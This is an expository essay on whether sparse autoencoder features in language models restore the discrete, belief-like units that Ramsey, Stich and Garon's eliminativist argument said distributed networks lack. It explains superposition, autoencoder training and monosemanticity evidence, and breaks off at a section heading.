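# Do sparse autoencoder features restore discrete units to distributed neural networks?

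## The argument that a network's knowledge has no separable parts

Eliminativism about the mind is the view that beliefs, desires, fears and similar states do not exist, just as witches and phlogiston do not exist. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, since each is directed at a proposition, such as that the train will be late. People explain one another's behaviour by citing such states (she left early because she believed the train would be late), a practice philosophers call folk psychology. According to William Ramsey's entry *Eliminative Materialism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativists hold that common sense is so wrong about the mind that nothing real has the causal and semantic properties people ascribe to beliefs.

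Some arguments for this view start from the poor record of folk theories such as folk physics and folk biology, which both turned out badly wrong. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) instead gives a four-part argument based on how artificial neural networks store what they have learned.

1. Common sense takes propositional attitudes to be discrete, meaningful and causally active states.
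2. Neural networks of a certain family contain no such states.
3. So if a network of that family gives the best account of human memory, nothing in human memory answers to the common-sense notion of a belief.
4. When nothing in a new theory answers to the things an old theory spoke of, the right conclusion is that those things do not exist.

If all this is true and human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs. The argument can now be tested with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that redescribe a large language model's internal activity in terms of separate units, many of which respond to something a person can name. If those units are what they appear to be, networks that look thoroughly distributed may have had discrete parts all along. Judging whether they did requires knowing exactly what Ramsey and colleagues thought the networks lacked.

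### What common sense expects of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues call the assumptions in the first premise, taken together, propositional modularity. The first is that propositional attitudes are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the others stay the same. The second is that they are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content and has its typical causes and effects because of that content. The third is that they produce other attitudes and eventually behaviour.

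Ramsey and colleagues illustrate discreteness with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They allow that Henry could hold this belief only against a background of others about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that learning where the keys are may lead him to further beliefs, such as that they are not in his jacket pocket. They claim only that, according to common sense, a person with that background can gain or lose one belief alone. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks this slightly too strong, because someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone has also forgotten that he unplugged something. A person who loses a belief presumably loses its trivial consequences too, and the test for discreteness has to allow for that.

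Causal role is the harder notion, and most of the argument depends on it. Alice, for example, wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. She goes to the office. Common sense holds that there is a fact about which desire caused her to go. Her desire to talk to her assistant may have been the only cause, even though her desire to send e-mail might have led her to go if she hadn't wanted to see her assistant.

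In the parallel case for belief, the butler has told Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. When he does infer it, there is, according to folk psychology, a definite fact about whether he inferred it from the hotel belief, the train belief, or both. He may have known for years that the hotel closes in that season and still not have used that knowledge in the inference.

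Psychologists already had models of memory with these properties. In a semantic network, each remembered proposition has its own node, joined by labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node removes only that proposition. A search activates some nodes and not others, so one can ask which memories took part. The models also support generalisations about content. For example, subjects who are told that the policeman arrested the hippie will, with a certain probability, remember it, however much they differ psychologically in other ways. Philosophers call a predicate projectable if it can appear in law-like generalisations such as this. "Remembers that the policeman arrested the hippie" is projectable, and the people who satisfy it form a natural kind for psychology.

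### Networks A and B

The rival models are connectionist networks, the ancestors of today's language models. These networks consist of simple units, each with a number called its activation. A unit computes its activation from a sum of the activations of the units feeding into it, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. Many units also add a constant, called a bias, to the sum. Activations change with every input, but the weights and biases stay fixed after training, and modellers usually regard them as storing the network's knowledge. In back-propagation, a training algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody specifies what the hidden units, those in the middle of the network, should respond to.

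Ramsey and colleagues confine their argument to networks that meet three restrictions. The weights and biases store information in a widely distributed way, the hidden units are hard to interpret as symbols, and the modeller offers the network as an account of cognition itself, not of the machinery that implements another psychological theory. The last restriction matters because a network that only implemented a semantic network, for example, would not count against the existence of beliefs.

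Their specimen, Network A, is tiny. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. That makes 64 weights into the hidden layer, 4 into the output unit and 5 biases, or 73 adjustable numbers in all. Each input is a sentence in a code of sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so that "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. In the standard form of such networks, hidden unit *j* computes

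*h*ⱼ = *f*(*b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ),

where the *x*ᵢ are the inputs, the *w*ᵢⱼ the weights, *b*ⱼ the bias, and *f* a function that squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. An output near 1 counts as "true" and one near 0 as "false". The training set consisted of ten truths (dogs have fur, fish have gills) and six falsehoods (fish have fleas, cats have fins). Training stopped when every truth gave an output above 0.9 and every falsehood one below 0.1. The finished network also gave the right answer for some sentences outside the training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

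The information that dogs have fur is not stored in a separate part of the network's 73 numbers. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each turn on eight input units, six of which they share. So 24 of the 32 first-layer weights that carry a signal for one sentence also carry a signal for the other, and all sixteen sentences use the same biases and output weights. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes this as common in trained networks, where many units and weights play a role in recognising many different patterns. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that, for a system like this, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a particular computation, so the question about Clouseau would have no answer.

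Network B was trained in the same way as network A, with one true proposition added, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one more node. Here, Ramsey and colleagues described the differences between the two trained networks as "many and widespread", and these differences did not correspond to the added proposition.

The pair also supports a second point. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others, trained on a few sentences more or fewer. Described in terms of units and weights, Ramsey and colleagues argue, these networks have nothing in common that could support a generalisation. They form "a chaotically disjunctive set", whereas common sense treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind. (Whether separately trained networks share as little as this is now in dispute.)

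The argument still has to get from "common sense is wrong about memory" to "there are no beliefs". A theory can be wrong about something that exists, as Ptolemy's was about the planets. Scientists kept temperature when it turned out to be the mean kinetic energy of molecules, but they dropped caloric, the fluid that an older theory identified with heat. Ramsey and colleagues admit that philosophers of science have no general rule for sorting such cases. They look for something in the new theory that could plausibly be identified with the old entity, and they call the result a judgement call. They mention William Lycan, who would give up large parts of the common-sense theory of belief and still say that the subject was belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich himself later came to doubt that any principled criterion separates terms that refer from terms that do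 not. Without one, neither the eliminativist nor the defender of belief has a clear question to answer. This step is the weakest part of the argument, and evidence about networks does little to strengthen it. Such evidence can help with the second premise, which is about what the networks contain.

### The search for a hidden code

Critics objected that the networks might encode their propositions discretely in a way that is hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues replied to three versions of this objection, and their replies determine what would count as a counterexample.

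One version rests on an analogy with word processing. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that someone who inspected every address still could not tell where the sentence is. Yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Trained networks might store knowledge in a similar way. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that such a covert discrete code was impossible, and that its discovery would leave their own argument "seriously undermined". But they held that the critic had to show that such a code was likely and not merely possible.

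The toy networks themselves partly support the concession. In the codes that Ramsey and colleagues print, the ninth and tenth input units are on only in "Fish have eggs" and off in all sixteen original sentences, so the eight weights leading out of those units have no effect on the network's answers to the original sentences. One could change these weights in Network B until the hidden units responded to "Fish have eggs" exactly as they do to "Fish have legs", which the network rejects, without changing the other sixteen answers. The network would then lose one proposition and keep the rest, as Henry does in his nap. This depends on an accident in the coding of one property, and it does not extend to the original sixteen sentences, none of which has input weights that it alone uses. Still, Ramsey and colleagues had called it senseless to ask which features of the network encode the added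 proposition, and these eight weights are at least a partial answer.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered a specific network as a counterexample to the argument of Ramsey and colleagues. They read that argument as assuming that when the same units and connections encode several representations, all of them must be active whenever one is. The network is meant to show that one can be active while others are not. It succeeds as a counterexample only if the parts that act discretely are also distributed, because the argument is limited to distributed networks.

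In another version of the objection, beliefs are patterns of activation. When "Dogs have fur" enters Network A, the four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), which can be treated as a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so beliefs would be discrete. Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns are too short-lived to be beliefs. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they have seldom used the belief. A person has an enormous number of such beliefs at once, but a network has at most one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for a given proposition only while that proposition is the input.

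The remaining version identifies the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern when given a certain proposition, much as a sugar cube is soluble even while dry. Such dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues argue that they are not separate from one another. Suppose that a network reacts to the proposition that the butler is lying, and that it is also disposed to react in certain ways to the propositions about the train and the hotel. The same weights underlie all these dispositions, so nothing would make it true that the train disposition contributed this time and the hotel disposition did not.

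Egan objects that these replies ask too much of a single state. She sees no reason why one account should cover both the beliefs a person merely has and those the person is now using to reason. She notes that the symbol-based models favoured by the other side don't provide such an account either, since they store too few symbols to cover everything a person believes. Her point has some force, and it allows a defender of belief to account for stored beliefs with weights and those in use with activations, provided that something connects the two.

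### Five conditions on a belief-like unit

One can infer from Ramsey and colleagues' examples and replies what a unit would need to count as a belief, though they never list the requirements.

1. It has a propositional meaning. A unit that stands for dogs, or for fur, is not yet a belief that dogs have fur. What Ramsey and colleagues failed to find were structures interpretable as "representations of individual propositions".
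2. It is a kind shared across systems. Different believers in the same proposition must have something in common that psychology can generalise over, which Networks A and B, on their account, do not.
3. It is active in some episodes and inert in others. This is the demand that Clouseau's inference makes.
4. It lasts while unused, like the belief about kangaroos.
5. It can be gained or lost singly, as when Henry forgets about the keys, with Egan's allowance for trivial consequences.

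A candidate can do well on some of the five conditions and fail others, as activation patterns and dispositions both do. A node in a semantic network meets all five, which is why Ramsey and colleagues used it as their contrast. The sections below apply the same conditions to sparse features.

### How far the argument reaches

The thesis is a conditional. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that human memory works like Network A, and thought it was too early to tell. They expected opponents of connectionism such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn to argue that, because people obviously have beliefs, the networks must be wrong as models of people. That argument would not refute the conditional, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true.

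Strictly, finding a hidden code would not refute the conditional either. Ramsey and colleagues define their family of networks as those in which it is impossible to isolate the representation of particular propositions in the units, weights and biases, so a network with a recoverable code for propositions was never a member. But the discovery would remove the reason for thinking that networks trained in the ordinary way belong to the family, and the argument would lose most of its interest.

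The argument also concerns human memory, but the new evidence comes from artificial networks. Looking inside a language model can show whether a system that keeps its knowledge in shared weights must lack discrete states, but not how people remember. The gap may be narrower than it was in 1990, since *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) notes that some cognitive scientists now regard the architectures behind language models as the best current theories of natural language. That claim is contested, though, and it concerns language rather than memory. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) keeps the old description of the models as sub-symbolic systems that process continuous vectors and not discrete propositional units. The study of sparse features calls that description into question.

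Some philosophers think that none of this could bear on whether beliefs exist. Egan grants that common sense treats beliefs as distinct internal causes, but denies that it holds any view about what realises them. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia plays a distinct role in molecular genetics even though the chemical structures that realise it may have no discrete role in biochemistry, and beliefs could be related to networks in the same way. Children of six or seven ascribe beliefs competently, and there is no evidence that they have opinions about cognitive architecture. On this minimal reading, folk psychology would be false if Martians were steering most human bodies by remote control, but hardly anything less fantastic would clearly falsify it. Bogdan reaches a similar conclusion through a dilemma in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*. If propositional modularity requires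 only that some mechanism implement discrete beliefs, connectionism does not threaten it; if it requires the mechanism itself to be modular, connectionism may threaten it, but nobody has shown that common sense requires this. In her *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan still rejects the idea that everyday talk of beliefs is an early form of cognitive science about inner sentences. On both views, no finding about sparse features settles whether beliefs exist. But if there is a fact about which belief moved Clouseau, something in him has to make it a fact, and a defender of the minimal reading still has to explain what that could be in a network without separable parts.

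## Superposition and how a sparse autoencoder takes it apart

Whether a distributed network has separable parts depends on which of three claims "distributed" is taken to mean. Spreading means that each item of information uses many units, sharing means that each unit serves many items, and inseparability means that no other description of the network's state gives each item a part of its own. Network A plainly shows spreading and sharing, but the eliminativist needs inseparability. If some other description did give each proposition its own part, there might be an answer to which parts contributed to Clouseau's inference.

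Items can be spread across the same units and still be separable, as a layer of two units shows. Suppose item A produces the activations (0.6, 0.8), item B produces (−0.8, 0.6), and the activations add when both items are present. If A is present at strength 2 and B at strength 1, the activations are (0.4, 2.2), and each number mixes contributions from both items. A's strength can be recovered by multiplying each activation by the matching number in A's pattern and adding the results, an operation called the dot product, which gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2. The same operation with B's pattern gives −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1. The two items therefore lie on separate axes that are tilted relative to the units. The network itself can also separate them, because a unit in the next layer with incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would respond to A but not to B.

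The units have no special standing in some parts of a language model, such as the residual stream, which is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could apply a random invertible transformation to such vectors and undo it in the weights that follow. This would change how many units each item uses but not what the model does. In Network A, however, each hidden unit squeezes its own sum, which makes the units' axes special. Even there, the fact that items overlap on the units is not yet a reason to think the items are inseparable.

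Inseparability is harder to state than the other two claims. If any description counts, it is always false, because one could list each possible state of a network with the items present in it. The claim is interesting only if the new description is restricted, for example to a limited number of directions that the network's own operations could read.

### Features below the level of concepts

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that the numerical variables in a connectionist network correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. He cites Rumelhart and McClelland's model for turning English verbs into their past tense, which represents "go" as a large pattern of activity over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". On this view, a concept is a complex pattern over many units,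 and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky rejected the alternative that each unit means roughly what a word means, because he thought simple interactions between such units could never support complex tasks such as answering questions.

Smolensky's view combines spreading and sharing, and comes close to inseparability. Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its representation of a cup without coffee from that of a cup with coffee. Smolensky tried this with rough, made-up features. The subtraction left a pattern that included hot liquid, burnt odour and brown liquid touching porcelain, which is coffee as it occurs in a cup. Starting from a can, a tree or a man would give a different pattern each time. These patterns bear a family resemblance, which is enough to explain why the network treats them alike, but no single pattern is the representation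 of coffee. Smolensky concluded that descriptions in terms of concepts would generally be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and that only descriptions in terms of units could be exact.

Most modern interpretability research assumes instead that researchers can describe a network's activations in terms of features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. Elhage and colleagues call this assumption decomposability. If coffee is such a feature, it should make the same contribution whether the coffee is in a cup or a can.

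In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran what amounts to Pylyshyn's subtraction on an image-recognition network. They took the network's vector for a picture of a pink ball, subtracted its vector for a ball, and added the remainder to its vector for an elephant. The result was close to the network's vector for a pink elephant. In a related test, the sum of the vectors for two separate pictures approximated the vector for one picture showing both things. Across ten further examples, this match was statistically significant for the network's vectors (p < 10⁻⁵) but not for the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). The evidence against strong context dependence is modest, because it comes from a few pictures and one network, and the match was only approximate, as Smolensky would have expected. But it is enough to make it reasonable to look for features that keep the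 same direction across contexts.

### More features than dimensions

Tilted axes can separate at most as many items as there are units, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A language model presumably represents far more properties than that. Many of its units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

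The explanation that Elhage and colleagues propose is superposition. Suppose that an activation vector *x* with *m* dimensions is a weighted sum of feature directions,

*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*f*ₙ,

where each *f*ᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1 and *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on the present input. The features are in superposition when *n* is larger than *m*. They cannot then all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly so. The number of directions that fit into a space with only small overlaps between them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

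The definition of a feature is less clear. Elhage and colleagues consider counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also consider counting only properties that humans can understand, but a network might find a useful property that nobody has thought of. Their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also assumes, importantly for this report, that large enough networks would have discrete units for these properties.

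Because feature directions overlap, the dot product of *x* with *f*ᵢ gives *a*ᵢ plus interference, which is a contribution from every other active feature in proportion to its overlap with *f*ᵢ. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap of about 1/64, where 1 would mean that they coincide. If 100 features are active at strength 1, the other 99 add noise of about 0.16 to the reading of any one of them, and a threshold can remove most of that. With 1,000 active features, the noise is about 0.5, and weak features become hard to tell from absent ones. Interference therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many the network has stored.

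Superposition requires sparsity, meaning that each feature is absent from most inputs. The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network could use the dimension for one feature and always output the average value of the other, or it could store one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. When only one feature is active, the sign shows which it is, and output units that turn negative sums into zero can read it without error. When both are active, they partly cancel. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 leave 0.2, which looks like a weak instance of one feature alone.

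Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the other, and takes a random value between 0 and 1 when present. Both are then present on 1% of inputs. The average squared error, summed over both features, is about 0.003 for the shared dimension and 0.031 for the dedicated one. If both features are always present, the errors are about 0.33 and 0.083, so sharing is much worse. The two arrangements have equal error when each feature is present on four sevenths of inputs.

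Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Their toy model is trained to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild the list with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU did not use superposition at any level of sparsity. The researchers also varied importance and sparsity with two features and one dimension, training ten networks at each setting, and found abrupt changes from one arrangement to another.

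Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, this would complicate Ramsey, Stich and Garon's exclusion of networks that merely implement another theory, since a network in superposition would roughly implement a system with discrete units. However, that system's units stand for features and not yet for propositions, and the simulation is imperfect. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks.

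Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, since they can also arise by accident in networks with enough dimensions for every feature, as *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions noise and sparse regularisation (a training pressure towards few active units) as possible causes. Storing features in superposition also takes far fewer resources than computing with them, according to *Spectral Superposition*. Interference affects weights as well as activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard interference in the weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining what a model does on one example to explaining the model in general. This obstacle bears directly on the 1990 argument, which was about knowledge stored in weights.

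### What a sparse autoencoder does

If activations are sums of a few features out of many, the task is to recover the features from the sums without knowing the features in advance. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to do this. They run a language model on a large body of text, record its activation vector at one place in the model for each token (a word or piece of a word), and train the autoencoder on these vectors. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used about 7 million vectors for some of their autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used activations from GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens for their largest.

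The autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the vectors it receives. In the version that Gao and colleagues use as their baseline, an encoder turns the activation vector *x* into a list *z* of hidden values, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *x̂* of the original:

*z* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *p*) + *e*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *p*

*E* and *D* are tables of weights, and *p* and *e* are biases. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one latent. Each latent has a row of *E*, which determines what it responds to, and a column of *D*, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The columns of *D* form the dictionary. The term "latent" helps distinguish the autoencoder's units from the features they are supposed to detect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that people use "feature" for several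 different ideas.

Training adjusts *E*, *D* and the biases to make the following quantity small, on average over the recorded vectors:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the total activation of the latents. The researchers choose the number λ, which sets the balance between the two. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector from a few latents. Without it, the autoencoder could reconstruct well by using a great many latents at once, and nothing would push them to line up with anything in particular. Training uses no labels or list of concepts. People or other models interpret the latents afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each one.

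The dictionary directions must also have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the latent activations, without making the code any sparser. They use the same weights for encoding and decoding, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should be much the same as the one that defines it. Many later designs use separate weights for each.

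Researchers want few latents to be active at once, but the number of active latents changes in jumps, so training by gradual adjustment can't reduce it directly. The penalty instead uses the sum of the activations, which changes smoothly but also pushes every active latent towards zero, making features look weaker than they are. Later variants try to avoid this. TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keep only the *k* largest latents on each input and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty. JumpReLU autoencoders, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learn a threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged. They penalise the number of active latents and use a special rule to train through the jumps. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes the benefit of the threshold as separating the decision whether a feature is active from the estimate of how strong it is.

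The reconstruction is never perfect. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of their autoencoder, which had 16 million latents. The model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero, but they consider this measure too lenient because zeroing the activations does so much harm. By both measures, the dictionary leaves out something that the model uses. This result fits Smolensky's claim that descriptions above the level of units are imprecise, but it also fits the simpler possibility that the autoencoders are not yet good enough.

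The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that natural images could be analysed as sparse combinations of learned elements, and they used this to model cells in the visual system. Cunningham and colleagues treat the search for features as the same mathematical problem. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out that in the original work, neurons were the sparse factors that explained the images. In interpretability research, neurons are instead the data, and the features are the sparse factors that explain them.

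### Three features in a plane

A small example shows what the penalty contributes. Take a layer with two units and three features, with directions spaced evenly around a circle:

*f*₁ = (1, 0), *f*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *f*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Suppose the layer's activations are (1, 0). One explanation is that *f*₁ is active at strength 1 and the others are absent. But the three directions add up to zero, so the strengths (1 + *c*, *c*, *c*) produce the same activations for every *c* of zero or more. The sparsity penalty favors *c* = 0, because it is proportional to the sum of the strengths, 1 + 3*c*. An autoencoder that already had the right dictionary would therefore produce (1, 0, 0), apart from the shrinkage described above. With λ = 0.2, the best value for the first latent is 0.9 instead of 1.

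The table compares simple dot products with the sparsest exact code for three cases. The last column ignores shrinkage.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activations | Dot products with *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ | Sparsest exact code |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

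When one feature is present, the dot products are correct once a ReLU has set the negative ones to zero. When two are present, interference halves both of their dot products, but the sparse code still gives the correct values. When all three are present, they cancel, and the activations are the same as when no feature is present. No method could recover the features from those activations, and the sparse code is wrong. Setting *c* to zero in the two-feature case therefore relies on the penalty's built-in assumption that the sparsest explanation is the true one. Whether that assumption holds depends on how the features occur in the world and how the network responds to them.

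The example also shows a limit of the autoencoder's encoder, which computes each latent in one step. To give the codes in the table, the first latent would have to equal 1 when *f*₁ occurs alone, when it occurs with *f*₂ and, by symmetry, when it occurs with *f*₃. Its row of encoder weights would then have to be perpendicular to both *f*₂ and *f*₃, which in a plane is possible only if all the weights are zero. But a latent with zero weights has the same value for every input. A slower method that searches for the best code for each input separately would avoid this problem.

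The sparsest code also does not always use the original features. A fourth dictionary direction, (1/2, √3/2), would let a single latent represent *f*₁ and *f*₂ when they occur together, with a penalty of 1 instead of 2. If the pair occurs often, training would favour a latent for the combination. Whether this would be an error depends on whether the network itself uses the combination as a unit, and the penalty does not depend on that.

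### When the recovery works

Recovering the features depends on three assumptions about the network. Its activations must be linear in the features, so that each feature adds its own direction in proportion to its strength. The features must be sparse. Their directions must also be close enough to perpendicular that different small sets of features do not produce the same vector. The three directions in the plane are so far from perpendicular that this ambiguity arises with only two active features, but spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions.

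When the assumptions hold and the dictionary is known, a branch of mathematics called compressed sensing gives a guarantee. Suppose there are *N* possible features and at most *K* are active at once. According to Klindt and colleagues, one can recover their strengths with high probability if the number of dimensions *M* is larger than some constant times

*K* log(*N*/*K*).

Leaving the constant aside, a million features with 100 active at once would need about 920 dimensions. Ten million features with 100 active would need only about 230 more, but a million with 1,000 active would need about 6,900 in total. So a model could in principle store a huge number of features in a few thousand dimensions and still allow them to be recovered, provided that any one input involves few of them. Stored knowledge seems to fit this condition well, since at any given moment a person is using almost none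 of what they know about kangaroos, hotels and trains. Features that are present on most inputs fit it less well, and *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent features may need cleaner directions of their own.

The guarantee does not apply directly to language models because nobody knows their dictionaries in advance, so the autoencoder has to learn the directions and the strengths together. Klindt and colleagues cite theorems showing that, under suitable conditions, sparse coding still recovers the true features except for their order and scale, neither of which matters here. If a trained network met these conditions, its activations would have one correct sparse description, and inseparability would be false of them, however widely each feature was spread over the units.

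Each step from the theorems to actual autoencoders weakens this conclusion. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery because their one-step encoders are too simple, and that more complex encoders do better. The linearity assumption is also open to question. Klindt and colleagues cite a theorem showing that networks trained to classify objects can end up with linear representations of the variables behind their data, but the theorem assumes that there are as many dimensions as variables, and in superposition there are fewer. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls linear representation a useful approximation at best, and there is direct evidence against it for some features.

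Finally, good reconstruction with few latents is not enough to show that the assumptions hold. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent at a time, by having latents everywhere in the space. Sharkey and colleagues similarly note that, in the limit, a very large and very sparse dictionary has one latent for each data point. Such a dictionary is little better than the list of all possible states that makes inseparability trivially false. To count against the eliminativist, a dictionary would need to be limited in size and have latents that mean something definite, and the evidence that they do has to come from the latents themselves.

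## Whether each unit has one meaning, and how broad that meaning is

A unit can hardly stand for a whole proposition unless it has some definite meaning, so this section starts with single concepts. A latent that seems to stand for Arabic script, for example, should fire only on Arabic script (specificity) and wherever Arabic script appears (sensitivity). Early work on sparse autoencoders mostly measured specificity. Researchers have since measured sensitivity too, and have also asked whether anything determines how broad a latent's concept should be.

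### Evidence that latents respond to one thing

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders of various widths on 8 billion activation vectors and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. They left out 168 latents that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million.

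Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. He scored inputs from bands across the whole range of each unit's activation, 412 bands from 162 latents and neurons in all. Researchers had tended to judge a unit by the inputs that activate it most strongly, where a polysemantic unit can appear to have only one meaning. The team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median band from a latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented.

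A single scorer from within the team is weak evidence, but automated tests supported the same conclusion. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples of what activates it, then used the explanation to identify the next tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Autoencoder training does not use a latent's effect on the model's output, so it did not force this match between what activates a latent and which tokens the latent makes more likely.

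Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script latent fires. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Weak activations matter less because they have less effect on the output, but Bricken and colleagues admit that they may reflect some polysemanticity. Interpretations generally fitted weak activations less well than strong ones, as one would expect if a latent's direction were slightly off. The Arabic-script latent also misses some Arabic. In a sample of texts, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", but another Arabic-script latent did.

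Bricken and colleagues tried to get such units without an autoencoder, by training a network to use very few neurons at a time, but still got polysemantic neurons. To explain why, they imagine a model with one on–off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for prediction can therefore favour units with several meanings even where superposition is impossible. Autoencoders learn from squared error, which need not favour such units.

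In May 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they never fired in 10 million tokens. That left the largest dictionary with some 12 million working latents.

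The team tested specificity on four latents chosen for their straightforward interpretations. Claude 3 Opus rated how well the input fitted the proposed meaning for about 1,000 activations of each latent, and it judged the inputs behind strong activations to be highly consistent with that meaning. A latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge also responded more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. The latents also fired on relevant images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text, so they were not merely detecting particular words.

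These are good results for four chosen latents, but they don't settle how broad a latent's meaning can be. One of the four is for the Golden Gate Bridge, another is for popular tourist attractions, including that bridge, and a third is for transport infrastructure, including bridges, ferries and even wormholes. Whether the third is monosemantic depends on whether transport infrastructure counts as a single concept or bridges and ferries count as separate ones. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, therefore define monosemanticity only relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

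### Stricter tests

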